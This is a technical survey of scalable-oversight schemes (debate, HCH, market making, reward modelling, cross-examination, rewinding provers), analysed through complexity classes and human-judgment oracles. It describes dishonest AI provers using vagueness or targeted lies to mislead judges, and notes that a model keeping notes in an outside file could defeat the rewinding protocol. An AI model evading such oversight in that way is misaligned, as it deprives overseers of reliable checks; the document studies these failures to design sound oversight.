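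A false total can't be the sum of two true parts, so Bob always has something to dispute. Counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes n rounds of halving in the debate. H adds and subtracts a few numbers and tests one number for primality, while the HCH tree tests 2ⁿ numbers.

Debaters can check a long computation in the same way. Alice states what the machine's memory holds halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and after n halvings only one of 2ⁿ steps remains. Irving and colleagues point out that this fails for a simulation with random events. Alice could choose the events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is wildly unlikely, leaving Bob no single step to dispute. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are written into the question, though they doubt that a practical model could learn to predict a chaotic process from those numbers.

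### One statement can replace many levels

Debate has a clear advantage over HCH when the depth is fixed. If a formula begins with ∃ for 50 variables and continues with ∀ for another 50, Alice can set all of her variables in one statement and Bob can set all of his in the next. HCH fixes one variable per level, so it needs 101 levels.

The holiday question shows the same thing. If H can compare two places, a two-statement debate finds the best place overall. Alice has to name it, because otherwise Bob wins by naming a better one. This works even for 2ⁿ places, where HCH needed n levels, as long as a place's name fits in one statement.

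HCH has to cover the options with sub-questions that H writes, whereas in debate, a debater with unlimited computing power searches through all of them and presents one.

Irving and colleagues suggest a way for amplification to match debate. They divide amplification into an Answerer, a Questioner that writes the sub-questions, and a Checker that combines the replies. Normally the Questioner learns to imitate the sub-questions that people ask. One could instead train it to do Bob's job by finding the sub-questions that best expose the Answerer's mistakes. The result would no longer strictly be HCH, since H would not choose the questions.

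### Comparing at equal depth

If both schemes may have polynomial depth, debate's advantage disappears, because each can imitate the other.

Alice and Bob can settle by debate what an HCH tree answers. Alice gives a record of the top node's run, including every sub-question and reply. Bob picks a reply he says is false, Alice gives the record for the node that sent it, and they continue this way down the tree. If H would not have acted as a record shows, Bob points this out and H checks that record. The debate needs one record per level, so its length is polynomial if the tree's depth is polynomial.

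In the other direction, H can work out who wins a debate by asking copies of itself about every possible next symbol of the transcript. H concludes that Alice wins if she wins in at least one continuation when it is her turn, or in all of them when it is Bob's. The tree of copies has about as many levels as the transcript has symbols.

The EXP result for weak HCH assumes trees with exponentially many levels. The matching debate would have exponentially many statements, which H could not read. So the list compares HCH of unlimited depth with debate of polynomial length.

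One can also give debate the longer depth. Irving and colleagues discuss a judge who can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time, and observe that this doesn't reduce debate's power in theory. With such a judge, a debate can continue for exponentially many rounds. Suppose Alice claims that in the cellular automaton of the section on unlimited depth, cell 0 contains a 0 at time 4, when it actually contains a 1. She then has to say what the three cells above it in the table held at time 3. If those three symbols wouldn't produce a 0, Bob stops the debate and H checks that single step. Otherwise at least one of them is false, because the true symbols produce a 1. Bob picks a false one, and the next round is about that cell. If the debate lasts four rounds, Alice ends up making a false claim about the starting row, which H can look up.

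H reads only the last claim and the reply to it, so t can be exponentially large. This debate is an alternating machine with polynomial memory, in which Alice's moves act as "or" and Bob's as "and". By the alternation theorem, such debates solve exactly the problems in EXP, the same class that weak HCH solves.

| Statements or levels | Debate | Weak HCH |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number k | The k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy | P |
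| Polynomially many | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Exponentially many, with H reading only the end of the debate | EXP | EXP |

People can easily overlook the extra depth they allow HCH. A debate has to take place before H can judge it, and nobody can run one with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds. In imitative amplification, M's replies replace everything further down the tree, so each training example involves a single H and looks the same however deep the tree is. But M can't give H correct replies about time t − 1 until it has learned them, so unless M generalizes, an exponentially deep tree takes exponentially many rounds of training.

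### Cross-examination

At OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles, with one debater defending a wrong answer. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by being vague, and this problem led the researchers to a form of debate that goes beyond PSPACE.

One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, which does displace more water, or the ice and the air together, which displace the same amount. When the honest debater attacked one part of the argument, the dishonest debater used whichever meaning saved that part. Explaining the trick took more words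 than the judge had time for.

Cross-examination deals with this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't adjust its answer to fit them. The debater can then quote the answer to the judge. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debater who claims there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The total reaches five only if 5 is counted twice. The honest debater asks an earlier copy what "between" means. If the copy says "greater than 5", the second range contains only the prime 7. If it says "5 or greater", the two ranges overlap, and their counts no longer add up to the total.

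An experiment by Irving and colleagues also suggests that early commitment makes lying harder. They trained a program to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the six pixels, and one of them tried to mislead the program. When the liar could win with any wrong guess, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. When the liar had to name a particular wrong digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of the time.

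In the complexity analogy, vagueness corresponds to objects too large for H to read. Barnes and colleagues consider a machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps on a tape longer than the whole transcript, so Alice can describe the halfway tape only vaguely. This does little harm in the first round, because the known start determines the halfway tape, and Bob can ask Alice about a cell where that tape differs from the one she needs to reach her false result. After two or more rounds, Alice has described the tape only vaguely at the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch. There may then be exponentially many middle tapes that fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many that fit some reading of the end, but none that fit both, so Bob can't tell which half to dispute.

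With cross-examination, Bob can ask a fresh copy of Alice what any cell holds at any time. Because the copies can't coordinate, their answers to all possible questions amount to one enormous table that Alice has committed to. If the answer to a question varies between copies, Bob can ask it twice and show H the contradiction. Bob is a copy of Alice and knows how she would answer, so he can find an error anywhere in the table and lead H to it.

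The tiling problem from the beginning shows how this gives NEXP. Alice claims that a set of tiles can cover an N-by-N floor with matching edges, where N has a thousand digits. Bob asks one copy which tile lies on some square and another copy which tile lies on the square next to it. If a valid plan exists, every copy can answer from the same one (such as the first in alphabetical order), and the edges always match. If no valid plan exists, every possible plan has two neighbouring tiles that clash. Bob knows where they are and asks about those two squares, and H compares the two edges.

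A single Alice who heard both questions could answer the second with a tile that fits her first answer. Bob has time for only polynomially many questions, so she might never run out of tiles that fit. She needs a plan only if she has to answer without knowing what she has already said.

The result is a lower bound, and NEXP is unlikely to be the exact class. If debate can decide a problem, it can also decide the problem's complement, because H can swap "yes" and "no". Cross-examination therefore also handles problems where a no answer has an exponentially long proof, and complexity theorists don't expect all of these to be in NEXP.

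HCH also has an exponentially large table, which holds M's answer to every question. But when the recursion ends, H's procedure determines each row from the rows below it, and an ordinary computer can fill in the whole table in exponential time. Alice may choose any table, and H only checks it for errors. Finding a valid plan for the floor may be much harder than following a procedure to fill in a table. The N in NEXP stands for "nondeterministic", which refers to this freedom to choose.

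Barnes and colleagues are not sure that training would find good play in this game. A debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent but has to agree with its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and nobody can coordinate in secret. They think such a game has no equilibrium, and a guarantee about optimal play is of little use if no optimal play exists. The guarantee also assumes that debaters can find one flaw in an exponentially large table. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to avoid this assumption.

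### Market making and recursive reward modelling

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes another scheme with two models. One, M, predicts what H will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The other, Adv, looks for something to tell H that will move H's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. M does best when it predicts an opinion that Adv can't shift.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that market making accesses EXP, but the proof depends on H ignoring most arguments. In the case of the automaton, when H is asked about a cell at time t, H accepts only arguments of the form "the cell contains a 1, because M predicts 0, 1 and 0 for these three cells at time t − 1". H can check that M makes those predictions and that the rule then gives a 1. If M is right about time t − 1 but wrong about time t, Adv can use such an argument to move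 H to the correct answer, so M would have done better to predict that answer. By induction, an optimal M is right about every t. H never checks whether the predictions for time t − 1 are correct, so H relies on M being optimal there too.

This is the cell-by-cell strategy of weak HCH, except that M's predictions replace the copies' replies. The number of levels is again unlimited. If arguments may contain pointers, H can instead follow a machine whose tape is a pair of linked lists, so market making accesses R.

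The literature gives three answers about the power of recursive reward modelling, in which trained assistants help people judge a model's work. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* credits Leike and colleagues with a proof that it accesses NP. This understates their analogy, in which reward modelling without assistants reaches NP and each layer of assistants adds a quantifier. The same post then raises the class to PSPACE, and Hubinger's follow-up to EXP.

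Both of Hubinger's proofs turn the scheme into imitation. H works out what it would have answered with M's help and rewards M more the closer M's answer is to that. M earns the most by answering exactly as H would, so everything proved for weak HCH also holds here. H needs only a measure of closeness that it can compute in polynomial time. The same method works for approval-based amplification, where H scores M's answers instead of writing its own.

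But the trick uses one model as both worker and assistant. In the scheme Leike and colleagues describe, each assistant has a simpler task than the model it helps to judge, and training proceeds one layer at a time. With a polynomial number of layers, the fair comparison is again with PSPACE.

The table puts the schemes together. "At least" marks results for which Hubinger or Barnes and colleagues give only a lower bound.

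| Scheme | What H does | Limit on depth or length | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of H alone | Answers | None needed | P |
| One model argues | Judges one statement | One statement | NP |
| Debate | Judges the whole transcript | Polynomially many statements | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH | Asks and combines | Polynomially many levels | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH | Asks and combines | Unlimited | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | Scores answers with M's help | Unlimited | At least EXP |
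| Recursive reward modelling | Scores work with M's help | Unlimited | At least EXP |
| Market making | Listens to one argument that quotes M | Unlimited | At least EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Judges the transcript and quoted answers | Polynomially many statements | At least NEXP |
| Market making with pointers | Listens to one argument that quotes M | Unlimited | At least R |
| Strong HCH | Asks and combines, using pointers | Unlimited | R |

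Debate with cross-examination ranks above weak HCH in this comparison, even though its debates are short, because the answers the models commit to can be exponentially large.

### How much of a debate H has to read

Classes such as PSPACE don't show how much of the judge's time a debate takes, because a polynomial-length transcript could still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* therefore counts the bits of the question and transcript that the judge has to look at. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of these bits that suffices. The transcript can be any length.

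The main argument uses circuits. A circuit is a network of gates. Each gate takes two bits, from the question or from other gates, and computes a function of them such as "and" or "or". The last gate gives the answer. Suppose a circuit with s gates solves the problem, and this time Alice argues that the answer is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate, either a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs or the last gate if Alice has given it the value 1.
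3. H reads Bob's number, which has log₂ s bits, and then three more bits: the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the gate is wrong, or if it is the last gate and has the value 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the answer really is 0, Alice can write the true values and Bob has nothing to point at. If it is 1, Alice has to get a gate wrong somewhere in order to end with a 0. An error can't come from nowhere, so there is a first wrong gate whose inputs are right, and Bob can point at it. H therefore needs to read at most

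log₂ s + 3

bits. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, a little over a million, that is 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

If the circuit is shallow, the debaters can instead play the formula game on it, walking from the last gate towards the question. At an "and" gate that should be 0, Alice points to an input that is 0, and at an "or" gate that should be 1, Bob points to an input that is 1. H reads one bit for each gate along the way and one bit of the question, so it reads one more bit than the depth of the circuit.

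For harder problems, the debaters apply the first method to H's own computation. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, H runs in polynomial time, so a circuit with polynomially many gates can do H's judging. After Alice and Bob hold the full debate, Alice writes out the circuit's evaluation of it gate by gate, and Bob points to an error. If the circuit has m gates, H reads log₂ m + 3 bits instead of reading the debate. This is O(log n) bits because m is polynomial in n.

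The converse also holds, so O(log n) bits suffice for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the machine also receives advice of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. Advice is needed because each length may have a different circuit. To prove the converse, suppose H reads a·log₂ n bits, and each bit can affect where it looks next. H could then look at fewer than nᵃ places in total. The debaters can leave out all other rounds, so the debate becomes polynomially long. The advice is a table of where H looks after each possible series of bits.

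The number of bits H reads can't go much lower. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits of the question, H must be able to look at any of them. Each bit it reads can determine where it looks next, so with ℓ reads it can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places. ℓ must therefore be at least log₂ n. Letting H choose at random where to look saves at most about three bits, even if H may be wrong a third of the time.

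A question of a million bits needs at least about 20 reads, since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. The paper gives this figure for any problem, however complex, but the upper bound depends on the problem. The formula gives 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates and 63 for one with n³ gates, which are both still tiny compared with a million.

It would be hard to prove that any particular problem in NP needs even slightly more than the minimum. By the formula, a proof that a problem needs log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, after decades of work on circuits.

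The saving requires Alice to write out H's judgment gate by gate, which nobody can do when H is a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open what happens when the judge is opaque or when the debate has to draw on human values. Other work treats human judgment as an oracle and counts the queries to it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports protocols that need only a constant number of queries, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to keep that number low.

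## Human judgment as a black box: which results still hold

The theorems so far treat H as a polynomial-time algorithm whose code we can read. If H is a person, we have no such code. We can ask the person questions and record the answers, but we can't see how the person produces them, so a person is more like an oracle than a known program.

In this model, H is a written procedure, and an oracle O supplies the judgment that nobody knows how to write down. O is a fixed function, and each query takes one step. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of checking a long legal contract drafted by a language model. A procedure can divide the contract into passages and combine the verdicts, but only a human can judge whether each passage is correct. An oracle can also represent a database such as the web.

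A result relativizes if, for every oracle O, it remains true when all parties, including dishonest ones, have access to O. The complexity classes also change, so PSPACE, for example, becomes the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory and access to O.

Chen and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute proposed in 2025: a result about proof systems has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Some of the most famous results in complexity theory do not relativize.

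### How a single prover reaches PSPACE

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power, who may lie, tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier of some claim. The verifier has no second debater to help, but can toss coins and ask questions that the prover can't predict. IP is the class of problems that such proofs can settle in polynomially many rounds, and by a theorem from around 1990, IP = PSPACE.

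The formula from the earlier trees shows the main idea. The expression

(x or y) and (not y or z)

is true for four of the eight assignments. Suppose the prover claims this, and the verifier wants to check it without trying every assignment. The verifier writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "a and b" with ab, "not a" with 1 − a, and "a or b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The expression becomes

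P(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz).

P agrees with the expression on 0s and 1s, so the claim is that its eight values there add up to 4. But P also has values at other numbers, and the proof uses them:

1. The prover adds up P over all values of y and z, leaving x open, and sends the result, 2x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 3, add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 3. Since 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, the claim is now that P adds up to 7 over y and z when x is 3.
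3. The prover sends the sum over z with y left open, (3 − 2y)(2 − y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 1, which add up to 7. The verifier picks y = 5, where the value is 21.
4. The prover sends P(3, 5, z) = 28 − 35z. Its values at 0 and 1 are 28 and −7, which add up to 21. The verifier picks z = 2, where the value should be −42, and confirms this by working out P(3, 5, 2) directly.

If the prover claims five satisfying assignments instead, its first message has to be a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 3x + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly differs from the true one at a randomly chosen x. At x = 3 the false line gives 10 instead of 7, and the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. At the end, the verifier catches the lie by calculating P itself. The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime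 p, and a false claim about this formula survives with probability at most 4/p.

In the debate about counting primes, Bob had to know which half of Alice's count was wrong. This protocol uses random numbers instead of relying on Bob's knowledge. For formulas with alternating quantifiers, it treats ∀ like "and" and ∃ like "or", with extra steps to keep the polynomials short.

### Where a person has no answer

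Now suppose a person's judgment replaces the formula "not y or z". Let y mean that a contract lets the supplier raise prices, and z that the customer can cancel. The person finds the contract acceptable unless the supplier can raise prices and the customer can't cancel. This is the same function as before, but the verifier now has only the oracle O(y, z) instead of a formula.

The last step of the protocol now needs the value at y = 5 and z = 2. The person can judge four kinds of contract, but no contract gives "the supplier may raise prices" the value 5.

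There is a mathematically correct value. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most one in each variable and agrees with the person's four answers, and at (5, 2) it equals

4·O(0, 0) − 8·O(0, 1) − 5·O(1, 0) + 10·O(1, 1).

The person's answers are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the polynomial's value at (5, 2) is 6, which matches 1 − y + yz. But the verifier needs all four answers to calculate it. If the judgment depended on 50 features of the contract, the verifier would need about 10¹⁵ answers. An unlimited prover could calculate the value, but the verifier could not check it. A random oracle that accepted the query (5, 2) would not help either, because its answer would almost certainly not fit the polynomial.

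In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recounts that in 1986 he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle for which some problems in co-NP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a short proof, have no interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. In 1989 Fortnow and three colleagues disproved this by using polynomials to show that every problem in co-NP has an interactive proof, and the full theorem IP = PSPACE soon followed.

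Fortnow also proves that the theorem holds again if the oracle can give the values of its own polynomial extension. Chen and colleagues use this kind of oracle in a protocol where the verifier makes only one query, at a random point. They suggest it for databases, because one can extend any database to a suitable polynomial. This doesn't work for a person, who can't supply the extra values.

The theorem MIP = NEXP has the same weakness. MIP is the class of problems that a verifier can settle by questioning several provers who can't communicate with one another. The proof again turns formulas into polynomials, so it doesn't relativize.

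### Why the formula game survives

Irving and colleagues' result for debate does relativize. Every value Alice and Bob choose is true or false, so when H evaluates the expression at the end, any query to O is about an actual contract. If Alice chooses z = 1 after Bob chooses y = 1, H queries O about a contract with price rises and a right to cancel, and the person can judge whether it is acceptable.

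This covers all of PSPACE because a quantified formula can contain clauses that query O. Fortnow states that deciding whether such formulas are true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE with the same oracle. Translating a problem into a formula doesn't require any queries.

This requires a stronger assumption about the debaters, because a false claim in the formula game fails only if the other debater finds the right moves. In the polynomial protocol, a dishonest prover fails with high probability whatever strategy it uses.

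The Institute's team compares what a verifier needs to reach three complexity classes when it is a known program and when it is a black box. For PSPACE, a known program needs only one untrusted prover, while a black box needs two competing provers. For NEXP, a known program needs two provers who can't communicate but may have planned their lies together beforehand. A black box needs two competing provers and cross-examination, which lets it question each prover repeatedly without the prover remembering earlier answers. For RE, a known program needs two provers who share an unlimited supply of entangled quantum particles, while a black box needs two competing provers who can commit to a table of unlimited size and exchange pointers into it.

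### Limits of the test

The team presents its rule as a heuristic, partly because they have no general definition of a non-relativizing result. Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which would be welcome because non-relativizing techniques are often stronger. The rule applies only where something like a person must check the answers. If a program can check them, as it can for formal mathematical proofs, the polynomial methods are available.

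Passing the test is also not enough, because an oracle that everyone can query represents human intuition and its limits but not the limits of the machines' own intuition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a second oracle to model those limits.

Fortnow warns against drawing conclusions about the ordinary world from random oracles, except that certain proof techniques can't settle a question. Human judgment is not a random function, and it may have structure that some future protocol could use. So when IP = PSPACE fails the test, the known proof gives no guarantee for a human judge, but some other single-prover method might still work with people.

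### Applying the test to HCH

The results for HCH still hold if every query to O has polynomial length. This follows from the earlier proofs in a few steps, but it is not a published theorem.

The upper bounds require only running H and answering its questions. A machine that evaluates a tree depth-first can pass each of H's queries to O and return the answer, which adds at most p(n) symbols to memory for each run. Memoization also still works because O is a fixed function, so two copies of H given the same question still give the same answer.

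For the PSPACE lower bound, H queries O at the leaves of the formula tree, where all the variables have values. The cell-by-cell simulation for EXP needs one change, because when the simulated machine queries O, its next state depends on the entire query and not just on three neighbouring cells. H therefore asks copies for each symbol of the query, assembles the query, and sends it to O.

The limit on query length matters here because a machine with exponential time could write an exponentially long query, which H could never assemble. Fortnow describes the same difficulty for the alternation theorem. If queries count towards an alternating machine's memory, the machine can't make the exponentially long queries that an exponential-time machine can. If they don't count, the other half of the theorem fails, because machines with polynomial memory can then make longer queries than alternating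 machines with polynomial time. A polynomial limit is natural for a human oracle, since nobody could read an exponentially long query.

With this limit, the classes P, PSPACE, EXP and R in the table for HCH become the same classes with access to O. The exponential-time upper bound that Yang and colleagues prove for self-calling systems already has this form, because it treats the language models and tools as oracles. It also already limits the length of queries and answers, because they count toward what each call may hold. Yang and colleagues state only upper bounds in this form.

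The oracle O could also replace the whole person, taking a question and the replies so far and returning either the next sub-question or a final answer. The upper bounds would hold for any person, however strangely they divided their questions. The lower bounds would hold only for a person willing to follow a written procedure, because the proofs use a different procedure for each problem.

However, an oracle may remove the tree's advantage over a single H. HCH with unlimited depth provably does more than H alone when there is no oracle, because P and EXP differ, but this fails for some oracles when queries are polynomially long. For example, let O return the answer of any tree that a query describes, provided the people in that tree send O only shorter queries. Each answer then depends only on answers to shorter queries, so the definition isn't circular. H could describe the tree, pad the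 description until it is long enough, and get the answer from O in one step. No person has such powers, but the example shows that a result about HCH can relativize without guaranteeing that consulting more people helps.

### Proofs without a truthful debater

Debate needs two equally able AI models with the right incentives, one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues find this last assumption particularly worrying and ask whether a single untrusted prover could be enough, even with an oracle.

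Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2025) that succinct arguments in the random oracle model cannot cover arbitrary computations that query the oracle. Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a computation that makes many queries to a random oracle and whose result depends on every answer. Suppose a person would judge each of a million passages, and the result is whether the number of rejected passages is odd. A prover could change the result by lying about a single passage, and a verifier who checked 1,000 passages at random would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the lie.

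Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions and says yes if more than 500 answers are yes. If 650 answers are yes, up to 149 answers can be wrong without changing the result, so the computation is 0.149-robust for that input. In other procedures, a wrong answer may change which questions come next. An answer then counts as wrong if it differs from O's answer to the question that was actually asked.

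One of their protocols for such computations works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the computation, lists every query and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. After this the prover can't change the list without being caught.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that the known procedure reaches the claimed result with the answers on the list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier sends the same queries to O to check the answers.

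If the claimed result is wrong, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong. The chance that all the checks miss them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < 1/e² ≈ 0.135.

For ε = 0.1, the verifier makes 20 queries, whether the list has a thousand entries or a billion. Repeating the protocol can make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

The cryptographic proof in step 2 can use the polynomial methods that failed earlier, because once the answers are on a list, the remaining computation needs no oracle and so nobody has to ask a person about the number 5.

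Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing the questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

### Why the formula tree is not robust

The trees that gave HCH the power of PSPACE generally lack robustness. In the tree for

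∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (not y or z),

suppose the eight leaves are questions to O. The formula is true because setting x to true works for both values of y. When y is also true, it works only because of the leaf where all three variables are true. If O's answer at that leaf changes to "false", the top node answers "false" as well.

Larger trees are less robust. Suppose a formula has 50 variables and its quantifiers alternate between ∃ and ∀, with 25 of each. To make a true formula false, a liar has to make both branches false at each ∃ but only one at each ∀. This takes at most 2²⁵ changed leaves, or about 34 million out of 10¹⁵. Making a false formula true takes no more, by the same argument with the quantifiers swapped. The tree is therefore not ε-robust for any ε of 2⁻²⁵ or more, and the protocol would need over 60 million queries. If all 50 quantifiers are ∃ and the formula is false,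 changing one leaf is enough to make it true.

Asking several people about every leaf doesn't solve this problem. With three people per leaf, a liar needs to change two answers instead of one, but the total number of answers has tripled, so the liar still needs to change only a tiny fraction of them. Solving the problem would require restructuring the computation so that no small group of leaves decides the result. Chen and colleagues leave open the general question of how redundancy can make a task robust.

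Robustness in this sense concerns a liar who picks the most damaging answers to change. Accidental mistakes by individual nodes are a separate problem.

### Rewinding the prover

In October 2026, Guan, Kalai and colleagues proposed a more efficient protocol for robust computations in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. In this protocol, the prover is an AI model running on a machine that the verifier controls, so the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state, and ask something else. The model then has no memory of the first question, much like the earlier copy of a debater in cross-examination.

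The prover again lists all the queries and answers, but this time it encodes them, together with a record of the computation, in a long string that it keeps to itself. The verifier asks for one symbol at a time, and before each question it restores the prover to the moment when it fixed this string. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the possible replies amount to a fixed string, even if the prover is lying. The verifier reads enough symbols to check the computation, then picks some of the recorded answers at random and compares them with O's.

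This makes the cryptographic fingerprint unnecessary, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues question whether it is wise for oversight to rely on cryptographic assumptions while AI is putting them under increasing scrutiny. They cite recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some logic problems are, and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that assumes these results are correct.

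The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore. For example, an AI agent with access to an outside file could record each question and adjust its later answers.

Guan and colleagues also prove that a rewindable prover is as powerful as several provers who can't communicate. For computations without an oracle, one rewindable prover therefore reaches NEXP. With an oracle, their protocol still requires robustness.

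They tested the protocol on the task from Irving and colleagues' debate experiment, in which a small program guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. They used this program as the oracle. Given an image and a candidate digit, the computation queried the oracle on many random sets of six pixels and output yes if most of the guesses matched the candidate. The number of queries ranged from 2⁸ to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

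The verifier made a median of about 76 queries across these sizes and 80 at the largest, where direct evaluation needed about 840,000 times as many. The number hardly grew because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. If 31% of the answers are wrong, the probability that 77 random checks all miss them is about 2⁻⁴¹, however long the list is.

The savings in time were smaller. The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million queries, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These ratios are unfavourable to the protocol because each query took almost no time, as the program looked up its guesses in a table. If a person took ten minutes to answer each query, the number of queries would matter far more than the rest of the verifier's work.

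The experiment is far from a realistic test. The researchers chose 50 images for which the computation was already robust. They concede that the verifier didn't need a prover for this task, since anyone can estimate a majority by sampling about as many guesses as the verifier checked. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and the experiment included neither.

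Both protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, even if running it would take too long. An HCH tree meets this condition if H follows a written procedure and consults human judgment only at set points. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI system's work on a task that nobody knows how to describe in this way.

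## What optimal-play results leave out: the cost of finding the answer

The complexity results for HCH, debate and market making all assume optimal play, which means the models reach the exact optimum of their training objective, however much computation that takes. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that nobody could build such models, so proofs about them don't show that any real system is safe.

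### The physical-machines argument

The argument has three premises:

- Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
- At their optimum, HCH, debate, market making and recursive reward modelling would solve problems outside P.
- Existing arguments for the safety of these schemes are about models at the optimum.

The first two imply that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally. Together with the third, they imply that the existing arguments don't establish the safety of anything people could train with these schemes. A trained system might still be safe for other reasons.

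Another commenter replied that the classes are only analogies, in which P stands for whatever H can do. The claim about physical machines then means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't, which is far less plausible. The claim has the same problem if the classes are taken literally, because if humans can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside it, then no machine can do anything that humans can't.

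The first commenter was willing to accept that AI gives people at most a polynomial speedup, but even that could be enormous. If people need n¹⁰ steps and a machine needs n², the machine is 10²⁴ times as fast at n = 1,000.

The defender of the analogy also granted that trained models won't be optimal, but thought it useful to know what would happen if they were. They trust a reinforcement learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it converges to the best policy given unlimited capacity and computing power, although no real run meets those conditions. This seems a reasonable minimum standard, since a scheme that fails even at its optimum is a poor candidate. But if finding the optimum takes exponentially more computation than anyone has, further training may not bring M close to it.

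Hubinger agreed that arguments about equilibrium don't necessarily carry over to real models. He thought the schemes need guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium, but he didn't count this problem against them.

### What the premises need

One objection in the thread was that a laptop can solve problems outside P if its owner waits long enough. The first commenter answered that "can" meant "can in practice", and that a laptop is strictly a finite-state machine. But if a machine handles only finitely many questions, a lookup table could replace it, so the problem it solves is in P. Complexity classes therefore can't rule out any one such machine. The premise has to be that, as questions get longer, the computation needed to answer them eventually exceeds every polynomial in their length.

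For EXP, this follows from the time hierarchy theorem. For PSPACE, the class that debates and trees of polynomial length reach, the argument also depends on the unproved conjecture that P and PSPACE differ, as the commenter noted.

The hierarchy theorem applies to a single program that handles questions of every length. With neural networks, people may instead build larger networks for longer questions. A series of networks, one for each length, is a circuit family, and its members need not have anything in common. Much less is known about what circuit families can't do.

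A slow program can produce answers that no circuit up to a chosen size matches. For questions of length n, it lists every circuit with at most n³ gates. It answers the first question as the minority of these circuits do, and crosses out the majority. It repeats this on each new question with the circuits that remain. Each question eliminates at least half of them, so none are left after about n⁴ questions. The program takes exponential time, so its answers define a problem in EXP that needs more than n³ gates. The same method works for n¹⁰⁰, but each size limit gives a different problem. The physical-machines argument would need a single problem in EXP whose required circuit size outgrows every polynomial, and this method doesn't provide one.

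This gap matters less in practice, because someone has to find the networks. Suppose a fixed training program produces the network for length n in polynomial time, using pseudorandom numbers from a fixed seed. Training the network and then running it is then a polynomial-time program, to which the hierarchy theorem applies. Only networks that no such training could produce might escape. (With truly random numbers the proof no longer works, although most theorists expect that randomness doesn't help here.)

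The premise about the schemes doesn't hold for every tree. If a tree has a fixed number of levels, or contains only polynomially many different questions, a polynomial-time M can be exactly optimal, because it can simulate the tree with memoization. The physical-machines argument doesn't apply to such trees, but they solve only problems in P, so they offer a speedup within P.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

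None of this depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 and which AI systems refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a formula whose clauses each contain three variables.

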